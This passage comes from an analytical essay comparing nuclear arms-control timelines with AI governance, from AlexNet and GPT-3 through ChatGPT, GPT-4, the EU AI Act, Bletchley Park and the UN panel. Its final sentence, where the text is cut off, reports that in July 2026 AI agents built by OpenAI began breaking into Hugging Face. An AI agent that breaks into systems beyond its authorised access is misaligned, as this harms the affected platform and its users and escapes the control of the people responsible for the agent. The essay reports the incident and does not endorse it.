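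Eisenhower wanted the countries with nuclear material to contribute some of it to a common bank, which would lend it out for peaceful uses. If the contributions were large enough, neither superpower would have enough left for a decisive attack. He presented this as a way to avoid the disputes over inspection that had defeated the Baruch Plan. But the United States promised 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, and the plan for the bank failed. Under Eisenhower, the American stockpile grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

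Eighty-one countries approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956, and the agency came into being on 29 July 1957. Fischer recalled in *Looking back*, an essay for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, that by then none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind was likely to begin soon. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, the IAEA hired no inspectors for two years and carried out its first safeguards inspection in 1962. A comparison that ends in July 1957 therefore ends at the founding of a scientific and technical body that had not yet inspected anything.

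The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970, 24.6 years after Hiroshima. Its members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. The Wilson Center's *Inspectors for Peace* dates the agency's far-reaching role as a verifier from 1970.

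### Whether Hiroshima caused the later institutions

Counting from Hiroshima to the IAEA or the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that the bombing started a process that ended with them. Modern Diplomacy's *Inspectors for Peace* (2024) says that after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the powers turned to controlling proliferation, and that this "eventually resulted" in the IAEA. The article reviews Röhrlich's history of the agency, but Röhrlich rejects that story. She calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved thought they could not stop it anyway. In her view, Eisenhower also wanted his proposal to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks, draw public attention from the military atom to the peaceful one, and shape the new world order.

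Holloway (2016), in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, finds that the Soviet government joined the agency because it hoped for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful uses of atomic energy. It also backed India and other developing countries that opposed safeguards, so the spread of the bomb was not its main concern.

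Chatham House, however, names a "deep fear of nuclear war" as one of the key motivations for both the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This contradicts Röhrlich less than it seems to, because it leaves room for other motives and because the fear of nuclear war in 1953 differed from the shock of 1945. Eisenhower warned of hydrogen weapons several hundred times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, and of two hostile powers that both had them, whereas in 1945 only the United States could have started a nuclear war.

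The timing also counts against the idea that shock alone was enough, since the lasting institutions did not come while it was fresh. Governments did create a body within six months, but it failed, and nearly eight years passed between its founding and Eisenhower's speech. Hiroshima contributed to this delay, because it made control seem urgent in Washington but also made a Soviet bomb seem urgent in Moscow, and the rivalry that followed blocked control for years. Fischer recounts that Stalin was reportedly shaken by the news and, two weeks after the bombing, put the chief of his secret police in charge of a crash programme to catch up.

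Hiroshima still mattered to what came later. The IAEA emerged from the failed UNAEC, according to the Toynbee Prize Foundation's (2024) review of Röhrlich's book, and Eisenhower designed his proposal around the reasons for that failure. The motives Röhrlich lists also depend partly on 1945, because Eisenhower would have had less need to distract the public from the atom's military uses if the public had not seen what the bomb did to two cities. Hiroshima was probably necessary for the IAEA to take something like the form it did, and plainly not sufficient, though there is no second case to check this against.

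The IAEA also differs from the body proposed in 1946. Oppenheimer's group wanted an authority that owned the dangerous plants, because they thought inspection would not work, whereas the IAEA inspects plants that others own. If the interval ends only when the body first proposed after Hiroshima is created, it is still open after 81 years.

### Counting from 1949, 1953 or 1962

If other events set the later institutions in motion, someone could count from those instead. The table gives the years from each candidate event to each institution. It dates the Cuban missile crisis from 22 October 1962, the day President Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles.

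| Start event | IAEA founded (July 1957) | Partial Test Ban Treaty signed (August 1963) | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force (March 1970) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 24.6 |
| First Soviet test, 29 August 1949 | 7.9 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| "Atoms for Peace", 8 December 1953 | 3.6 | 9.7 | 16.2 |
| Cuban missile crisis, 22 October 1962 | – | 0.8 | 7.4 |

The 1949 Soviet test is a reasonable start for the IAEA because it ended the monopoly that the Atomic Energy Act was meant to protect. Once other countries had the secret, a policy of keeping it made little sense. Eisenhower said as much in 1953, and Fischer thinks the real choice by then was whether to try to preserve what secrecy remained or to take the lead in making sure that nuclear technology spread under controls. But if the test led to the IAEA, it did so slowly. It did not bring governments back to serious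 talks on control, and in Washington its main results in the next few years were the hydrogen bomb and, in April 1950, a new national security strategy.

Counting from Eisenhower's speech has better support among people who have studied the agency. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* calls the speech the "genesis" of the IAEA. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* says that the world saw the need for a nuclear institution only in 1953, which overlooks the 47 governments that voted for one in 1946. It calls the negotiations an incredible feat that took "only four years". Röhrlich, who teaches at the same university, gets over a decade because she counts from the end of the war. Both counts are correct, but they give opposite impressions of how quickly the agency was created.

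The 1953 proposal for an agency was already part of governments' response, so a count that starts there measures how long they took to negotiate and leaves out the years in which they did nothing. Counted the same way, from the Washington declaration that proposed it, the UNAEC took 70 days to create. Measuring how quickly governments reacted to a danger requires starting from a dangerous event, or at least a warning of danger.

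The Cuban crisis easily passes that test. Counted from Kennedy's broadcast, the test-ban treaty took 287 days, or just over nine months, instead of the 18 years in Schmidt's remark. The crisis may well have made both leaders more willing to settle. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a test ban since October 1958, and Ireland had brought a resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons to the General Assembly that same month. Fischer dates the shared American and Soviet interest in stopping the spread to the early 1960s, and says that after 1963 the two countries kept their Cold War disputes out of the IAEA's meetings. The crisis therefore seems more likely to have sped up work already under way than to have started it.

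Starting the count at the last alarming event before each institution makes almost any treaty look prompt, because the Cold War produced a new alarm every few years. It also leaves out the alarms that led to no treaty. Starting from Hiroshima avoids both problems, because the date does not depend on which institutions followed. It works well for the UNAEC and the Atomic Energy Act, which governments created in direct response to the bomb. For the IAEA and the two treaties, it measures how long people lived with a known danger before those institutions existed. The rivalry between two governments took up most of that time.

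## Starting from AlexNet or GPT-3

The two earlier AI start dates are AlexNet (2012) and GPT-3 (2020), both technical results that specialists noticed first. Anyone who counts from either one has to show that an attentive government could have learned something from it about the dangers people now want to control.

### How AlexNet won

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on part of it. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then ran them on new pictures whose labels they could not see. In the third contest, a program made five guesses for each picture, because a photograph often contains more than one object (ImageNet 2012). The error rate was the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong.

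Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest. ImageNet's published results give its error rate as 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The Toronto team had trained that version on extra pictures, but a version trained only on the supplied ones had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, so the gap on equal data was just under ten percentage points. The previous year's winner had an error rate of 25.8 per cent, about the same as the Tokyo team's, which suggests that the older methods had stalled.

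In those older methods, people decided which features of a picture, such as textures and colours, a program should measure, whereas AlexNet learned its own features. It had 60 million parameters, which are numbers adjusted little by little during training to reduce the network's mistakes. Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that the training took five or six days on two graphics chips, in a computer that Krizhevsky kept in his bedroom at his parents' house.

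Other researchers soon switched to deep neural networks (those with many layers). Nobody had entered one in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), records that the vast majority of entries used deep neural networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. The winning error rate fell to 6.7 per cent in 2014 and 3.57 per cent in 2015. A trained person gets about 5 per cent wrong, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

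Companies invested in deep learning after AlexNet for a reason already given in the AlexNet paper. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) reprinted their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, with a new prologue and epilogue. In the original text, they wrote that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets". A company that could afford more chips and data had good reason to expect better results. Google bought the firm the three had founded, and by 2017 Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were also using deep networks widely.

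### What AlexNet did not show

AlexNet could only sort photographs into 1,000 categories. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the paper that introduced it, expresses the hope of eventually using such networks on video and says they still had "many orders of magnitude to go" to match human vision. The contest's organisers called 2012 a turning point for "large-scale object recognition", a much narrower claim than calling it a turning point for AI.

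Hsu reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of this kind of network, called the result a turning point for AI at the meeting in Florence where Krizhevsky presented it, but that veteran vision researchers were unconvinced. LeCun had good grounds. Hinton's students had already had success with speech, so success with pictures suggested that one learning method might work for many problems. But each problem still needed its own network and its own labelled examples. People who fear that AI could escape human control or help someone make a weapon are worried about a single system with many uses, which this method had not yet produced.

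Some people were already warning about catastrophe from advanced AI in 2012. MIRI, the organisation behind the study of Szilárd, had existed since 2000 under another name. Its arguments concerned hypothetical future machines and did not depend on progress in image recognition. An official who read the AlexNet paper carefully in 2012 might have foreseen better photo search and perhaps better surveillance cameras, but the paper contained nothing about catastrophic risk.

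### GPT-3 and the effect of size

GPT-3 gave officials more information to act on than AlexNet did. It is a language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI described it on 28 May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which reports that it has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion.

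Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of examples or more for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could instead include a few examples in the request, without changing the model's parameters. For instance, a user could type several English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence, and the model would translate the last one. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning and typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples.

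GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of trivia questions correctly from memory when given no examples, 68.0 per cent when given one and 71.2 per cent when given several. The last figure matched or beat every system trained specially for the task under the same conditions. GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic and write short news articles that people had difficulty telling from human ones. It did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

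The most important evidence for a start date is how performance changed with model size. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and compared their average accuracy on 42 benchmarks. Accuracy rose with size, and it rose faster when the models were given examples. The researchers had expected this, because earlier work had found that a model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as it grew. They built GPT-3 partly to find out whether few-shot learning would improve in the same way. They warned that the average was not a rigorous measure in itself.

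*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reported that specialists at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more text, and that several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. One participant compared the work to large particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different skills. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, also reported the link between model size and accuracy, so by March 2021 a policymaker could have learned about it without reading a technical paper.

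### Who could use GPT-3

Few people could try GPT-3 at first. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced a service that let outside programmers send text to its models and receive text back, but they had to request access. The company said it was starting with a private test because it could not "anticipate all of the possible consequences of this technology" (quoted in Gilbane, *OpenAI releases API for a general purpose text in text out interface*, 2020). It promised to cut off anyone who used the service for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

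*Generation Text* reported that testers showed the model writing business memos, blog posts and computer code. Their examples spread on social media that summer. By March 2021 OpenAI counted more than 300 applications built on GPT-3 and "tens of thousands" of developers, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported that OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021. Developers in supported countries could then sign up without waiting, under conditions meant to prevent harm. This change came almost 18 months after the GPT-3 paper and about a year before ChatGPT.

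These stages explain why people date GPT-3 differently. The AI Index puts its unveiling in July 2020, and AIwire puts its debut in June. Choosing between May, June and July hardly affects an interval of several years, but a count from November 2021 would be a year and a half shorter. The paper is the better starting point for measuring from when specialists could have known about the model. OpenAI restricted the model's use but published its size, its test results and the effect of scale. By contrast, almost nobody outside the Manhattan Project could learn about the Chicago reactor.

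### Governance before ChatGPT

Several government efforts on AI in these years would serve as finish events. In May 2019 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a set of legally non-binding AI principles together with a few other governments. They agreed that AI should respect human rights and fairness, that people should be able to understand and challenge its results, and that systems should be robust, secure and safe.

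The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began on 15 June 2020, 18 days after the GPT-3 paper. France and Canada had led its creation, and people apparently expected an AI version of the international panel that assesses climate science. According to Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?*, the Trump administration insisted on terms that excluded national defence and barred the partnership from developing "high-level AI norms or policy". For at least three years, its steering committee took this to mean that experts could not study the governance of AI at all. The experts chose their own projects, worked as volunteers and mostly sat in the audience at the first two annual meetings. Bryson was one of them, so the paper gives a frustrated insider's account, though the wording of the terms supports it.

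In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States was not a member at the time. Under the recommendation, AI should not be used for mass surveillance or for scoring citizens' behaviour, and people should not leave life-and-death decisions to machines.

China went further than any of these bodies by making its rules law. From 1 March 2022 it regulated the algorithms that choose what people see online. Companies had to let users turn off personalised recommendations and could not use algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices. Services able to sway public opinion had to register their algorithms with the government. These rules dealt with feeds, shopping and delivery apps that were already in wide use, and were not much influenced by either AlexNet or GPT-3.

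Discrimination, surveillance and manipulation are still debated, and the OECD, UNESCO and China had all addressed some of these dangers before ChatGPT was released. Catastrophic misuse and loss of human control, which are also debated now, received very little attention. None of the four measures required developers to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, or limited how powerful a model could be. The OECD's safety principle was broad enough to cover such cases, but governments waited until May 2024 to add that people should be able to override or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

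This fits with Hatz's observation that the OECD principles and the EU AI Act draw on product safety law and responsible innovation rather than on nuclear models. Product safety law assumes that a product has a particular use, as most AI systems did in 2019. There were exceptions to the general neglect. In its national AI strategy of September 2021, the British government said that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously, though it did not set up its institute for testing advanced models until more than two years later.

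### Foresight and hindsight

The case for counting from AlexNet is that specialists could see the direction of progress. LeCun recognised the importance of the result within days, most of his field agreed within about two years, and the AlexNet paper explained that more computing power and data would bring further gains. Governments could have hired people who understood this. Someone who wants to know how long governments had to build expertise before AI became powerful can reasonably start in 2012.

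The main objection to these start dates is hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who were told how a historical episode ended judged that ending more likely than people who were not. We choose technical milestones with a similar bias, because we know which line of research succeeded and look back for its beginning. We could easily place that beginning elsewhere. Hsu describes DanNet, a Swiss laboratory's network that ran on the same kind of chips and won four image recognition contests in 2011, though on smaller collections of pictures. Hinton and two colleagues had popularised the training method in 1986. In 2016 many people thought the milestone was AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. If game-playing programs had led to today's most capable systems, people would probably count from AlphaGo, and AlexNet would matter mainly to historians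 of computer vision.

Researchers in AlexNet's field saw its importance at the time and switched methods in 2013, years before ChatGPT. But it takes hindsight to treat a breakthrough in image recognition as the moment when governments should have begun to control dangerous general systems.

GPT-3 is less open to this objection. One model could already attempt many tasks, and Brown and colleagues had published evidence that larger models would do better. An adviser could have shown a minister the results in the summer of 2020 and asked what a model a hundred times larger might do. But hindsight still affects the choice of GPT-3 over earlier language models. Brown and colleagues list a series of models that grew from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in about two years, with improvements at each step. The series includes GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 because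 of concerns about misuse. For someone looking for the first public warning from a developer, that month is arguably a better start date than the publication of the GPT-3 paper.

The benchmarks also measured accuracy rather than danger. Readers could infer that later models would answer more questions correctly, but they needed a further step to infer that those models might help with a cyberattack. The paper's discussion of social effects has headings for misuse, bias and energy use, but none for loss of control. Even misuse was hard to predict. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, which looks back on the company's first two years of offering access, reports that abuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most.

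GPT-3 seems a better starting point than AlexNet for measuring how quickly governments responded to general-purpose AI, provided the count starts when informed specialists could have raised the alarm, rather than when governments or the public received a warning. AlexNet is better suited to measuring how long governments had to prepare for deep learning of any kind.

The table shows the number of years from each start event to the measures described above and to the EU AI Act. It dates AlexNet to 13 October 2012, when ImageNet released the full results.

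| Finish event | Years from AlexNet | Years from the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles adopted, May 2019 | 6.6 | −1.0 |
| GPAI launched, June 2020 | 7.7 | 0.05 |
| UNESCO recommendation adopted, November 2021 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| China's recommendation-algorithm rules in force, March 2022 | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| EU AI Act in force, August 2024 | 11.8 | 4.2 |

The OECD principles came a year before GPT-3, so the interval is negative, as it is from Hiroshima to the Quebec Agreement. GPAI came 18 days after the GPT-3 paper, but governments had planned the partnership before the paper appeared, so the short interval doesn't show a quick response either. Of the five, the EU AI Act is the broadest binding law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, 11.8 years (4,310 days) after the AlexNet results and 4.2 years (1,526 days) after the GPT-3 paper.

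## Starting from ChatGPT or GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 104 days later, on 14 March 2023. Starting from either date gives much shorter intervals than starting from GPT-3. The EU AI Act, for instance, came into force less than two years after either release but more than four years after the GPT-3 paper. The two dates suit different questions, because ChatGPT let the public talk to a language model and GPT-4 greatly improved what such a model could do.

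### Public access in November 2022

ChatGPT was a modest technical advance. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a free "research preview" and said the model behind it came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. OpenAI trained the model to imitate sample conversations written by people, then had people rank several of its answers to the same request and adjusted it towards the answers they preferred. It had trained an earlier model, InstructGPT, in almost the same way. The main novelty was that people could now talk to the model on a web page without writing any code.

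Some of OpenAI's staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. A Pew Research Center poll found that 14 per cent of American adults had tried it by March 2023.

News coverage also grew quickly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted articles on AI across a range of news sites and found that the monthly average rose from 132 before ChatGPT's release to 842 after it. The rise began around the end of November 2022, so GPT-4 cannot have started it. Some of the sites had published very little about AI until then.

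### Measured ability in March 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the new model with GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI estimated that these scores were at about the 90th and 10th percentiles of test-takers. On multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4 per cent right and GPT-3.5 got 70.0 per cent. On short programming tasks, the figures were 67.0 and 48.1 per cent. But progress was uneven, as the two models got the same low mark in an English language exam for school pupils and both ranked in the bottom 5 per cent in competitive programming.

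The bar exam result got the most publicity, but the reported percentile was probably too high. Martinez (2024) re-examined it against more representative groups of test-takers. According to the summary of his findings in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), GPT-4 reached only the 68th percentile of July test-takers and scored slightly below the median qualified attorney. The lower percentile changes the comparison with people but not the 85-point gain over GPT-3.5.

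Most people had little chance to notice that gain. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the difference between the two models "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appears when a task is complex enough. At first, the company offered GPT-4 only to paying subscribers and to programmers who joined a waiting list.

GPT-4's release gave governments better evidence of danger than GPT-3's had. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, had tried to provoke harmful behavior from the model. OpenAI used their findings to improve the model's refusals of requests such as how to make dangerous chemicals, and published an account of the risks it foresaw. It did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used, citing competition and safety.

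OpenAI itself knew about GPT-4's abilities well before March 2023. It had spent six months adjusting the model's behaviour, so a trained version must have existed by about September 2022, before the public had seen ChatGPT. It had also predicted the model's accuracy at guessing the next piece of text, using this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the model's error, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI estimated from smaller models. Some of those models used 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, and it proved accurate. The company could therefore have given a government some warning months before the release, though it still found some abilities hard to predict.

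### Attention in legislatures

How often legislators mention AI is a rough measure of political attention. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 1,247 mentions in the proceedings of 80 countries' legislatures in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of 74 per cent. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so almost all of the 2022 mentions came before it. Members of the US Congress proposed 88 AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

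Legislators were already paying more attention to AI before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) found that mentions had grown nearly 6.5 times between 2016 and 2022, or about 37 per cent a year. Growth in 2023 was about twice that rate. The count of witnesses is better evidence of a change because, as Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* describes, it had stayed low and steady from 2020 to 2022.

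Counts of mentions are not very precise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 1,557 mentions for 2023, from 75 countries, which is 28 per cent below the previous edition's figure for the same year, so only numbers from the same edition are safe to compare. In the 2025 edition's count, mentions rose by a further 21 per cent in 2024. A yearly count also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, because both could have influenced most of what legislators said in 2023.

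Although people were talking more about AI, legislatures did not immediately pass more laws on it. Across 128 countries, they passed 39 AI-related bills in 2022 and 28 in 2023, and Congress passed only one of the 181 that its members had proposed. Many laws take longer than a year to pass, so the fall is weak evidence about ChatGPT's eventual effect. AI also remained a small part of politics. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that AI took up 1.06 per cent of substantive speech in 2023 and 1.70 per cent in 2026. *Setting the AI Agenda*, by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), examined opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers and tentatively concluded that academics were leading the debate there while politicians were fairly quiet.

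### What governments did in the first year

Italy acted first, using an existing law. About four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority accused OpenAI of collecting users' data unlawfully and failing to keep unsuitable material from children (Kikuchi, 2024, *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*). OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it within weeks, after making changes. The authority could act this quickly because it had existed for years and needed no new powers.

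China's new rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or other material) came into force on 15 August 2023, 258 days after ChatGPT's release. They apply to services for the public. An earlier draft would have required companies to ensure that their training data were true and accurate, but Stanford HAI notes that the final version requires only "effective measures" to improve the data. The rules are still in force, and in March 2025 Chinese regulators added a requirement to label AI-generated content.

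In July 2023, President Biden obtained voluntary promises from seven companies in the United States to test their systems before release and share information about risks. On 30 October he signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he issued a replacement intended to remove regulatory barriers to AI.

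The interval from ChatGPT to Biden's order is 334 days, slightly less than the 360 days from Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act. But Congress passed the Act, so a president could not revoke it alone, as he could an executive order. Congress has not passed a comparable law on AI, so the states have done more of the legislating. In September 2025, California enacted what Stanford HAI calls a landmark law, which requires large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. That December, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

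Britain's AI safety institute grew out of a government task force that began work in April 2023 and was modelled on the country's Covid vaccine unit. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a meeting that May between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After discussing economic opportunities, Sunak surprised them by turning to the risks. He persuaded each of them to let the task force test new models before release and invited them to a summit in November.

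The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on AI safety, and Britain announced its institute on the second day. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) writes that participants also backed an international scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Cuéllar thought that the next generation of models could pose new risks unless governments acted quickly.

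The institute's founding date is partly a matter of naming, since the task force was already gaining access to companies' models before November. If the count ends with the task force instead, the interval is between four and five months from ChatGPT and less than seven weeks from GPT-4.

Both governments later dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, Britain in February 2025 and the United States in June 2025. In February, both also refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported at a summit in Paris.

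### Slower work between governments

Several governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, 721 days after ChatGPT's release. Two months earlier, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) had proposed that the network could grow into an international agency that monitors and eventually inspects AI development. Belfield warned that building such institutions might take years or decades. The network has remained a forum where institutes compare methods and run joint tests. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

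The UN took longer. On 26 August 2025, exactly 1,000 days after ChatGPT's release, the General Assembly approved an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a series of meetings on AI governance. Klyman and Piliero recall that Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA as governments began to debate generative AI. The Assembly approved something much weaker. The panel's 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026, assess research for governments and have no authority to inspect companies or data centres.

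### Laws already under way

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 588 days before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use into four levels of risk. It banned the worst uses, put strict duties on high-risk ones and left harmless ones such as spam filters alone. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) reports that the 27 member states agreed on their version on 6 December 2022. That was six days after the release, so they had settled its content before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

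A chatbot does not easily fit a law organised by intended use, because people use it for almost anything. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), ChatGPT's rapid adoption surprised European policymakers and led them to add separate rules for general-purpose AI. This is mostly right, but the member states' text of December 2022 already had a short section on general-purpose systems, which left the Commission to decide the detailed requirements later.

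The European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the Act went much further, with detailed rules for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes it as the only draft with such detailed rules. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

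Under the final Act, every company that provides a general-purpose model must follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training material. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the member states' version had such a threshold, so the chapter on general-purpose models is the best evidence that the two releases changed the law.

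The Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the proposal for this law. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

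The Act took 1,198 days from proposal to entry into force, and 49 per cent of that time had passed when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU spent the remaining 610 days extending and finishing a law it had already drafted. If the Commission had started on the day of the release and the process had taken just as long, the Act would have come into force in March 2026. The EU might have worked faster under public pressure, but the usual count from ChatGPT makes it look faster than it was.

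China offers a smaller example of how counting from ChatGPT's release can make a government look faster than it was. On 25 November 2022, five days before the release, three government agencies issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Providers had to verify users' identities, prevent illegal content and obtain consent before editing someone's face or voice. The rules came into force on 10 January 2023, 41 days after ChatGPT's release, but the agencies had published a draft a year earlier. The rules already covered software that answers questions in conversation, so the generative-AI measures of August 2023 extended an existing system. The timing of those measures still suggests that ChatGPT influenced them, since regulators published a draft in April 2023, little more than four months after its release.

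### Choosing between the two releases

ChatGPT is the better start event for measuring how quickly governments responded to public attention. The growth in news coverage began with its release, as did the wider debate in which officials took up the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Its importance was also obvious within weeks, so choosing it requires less hindsight than choosing AlexNet or GPT-3.

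The case for starting from GPT-4 is stronger when the finish event is a body that tests advanced models or a rule that applies only to them. Cuéllar writes that the delegates at Bletchley acted because they recognised how fast the most advanced systems were improving, a concern about capability rather than popularity. He also used GPT-4 as the baseline for the next generation of models, which he expected to use perhaps ten times as much computing power. Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 calculations was about five times the figure for GPT-4. But officials might have paid less attention to GPT-4 if ChatGPT had not already made AI a political subject, and nobody can observe what they would have done after only one of the two releases.

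The choice of start date matters less for later institutions, as it did with the nuclear dates. The 104 days between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are 31 per cent of the time from ChatGPT to Britain's institute, but only 10 per cent of the time to the UN resolution.

| Finish event | Days from ChatGPT | Days from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| China's deep-synthesis rules issued, 25 November 2022 | −5 | −109 |
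| China's generative-AI measures in force, 15 August 2023 | 258 | 154 |
| US Executive Order 14110 signed, 30 October 2023 | 334 | 230 |
| UK AI Safety Institute announced, 2 November 2023 | 337 | 233 |
| EU AI Act in force, 1 August 2024 | 610 | 506 |
| Network of institutes first met, 20 November 2024 | 721 | 617 |
| UN scientific panel approved, 26 August 2025 | 1,000 | 896 |

Of these finish events, Britain's institute is the most directly connected to the two releases, because the government had no such body before them and set up the task force soon after GPT-4. The institute came 337 days after ChatGPT and 233 days after GPT-4.

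## Whether AI has had an event like Hiroshima

Unlike the Hiroshima bomb, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got governments' attention without killing anyone. Many people who compare the two technologies therefore say AI has not yet had its Hiroshima. If they are right, anyone who wants to measure the speed of governance from a disaster for both technologies has no start date for AI.

Yvette Cooper took this view in July 2026, when she was Britain's foreign secretary. *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026) reports her argument that countries reached agreements on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima had shown what they could do. "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act," she wrote. Her history is right apart from the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943. But her essay, *Britain's place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026), appeared on 6 July, five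 days before AI agents built by OpenAI began to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

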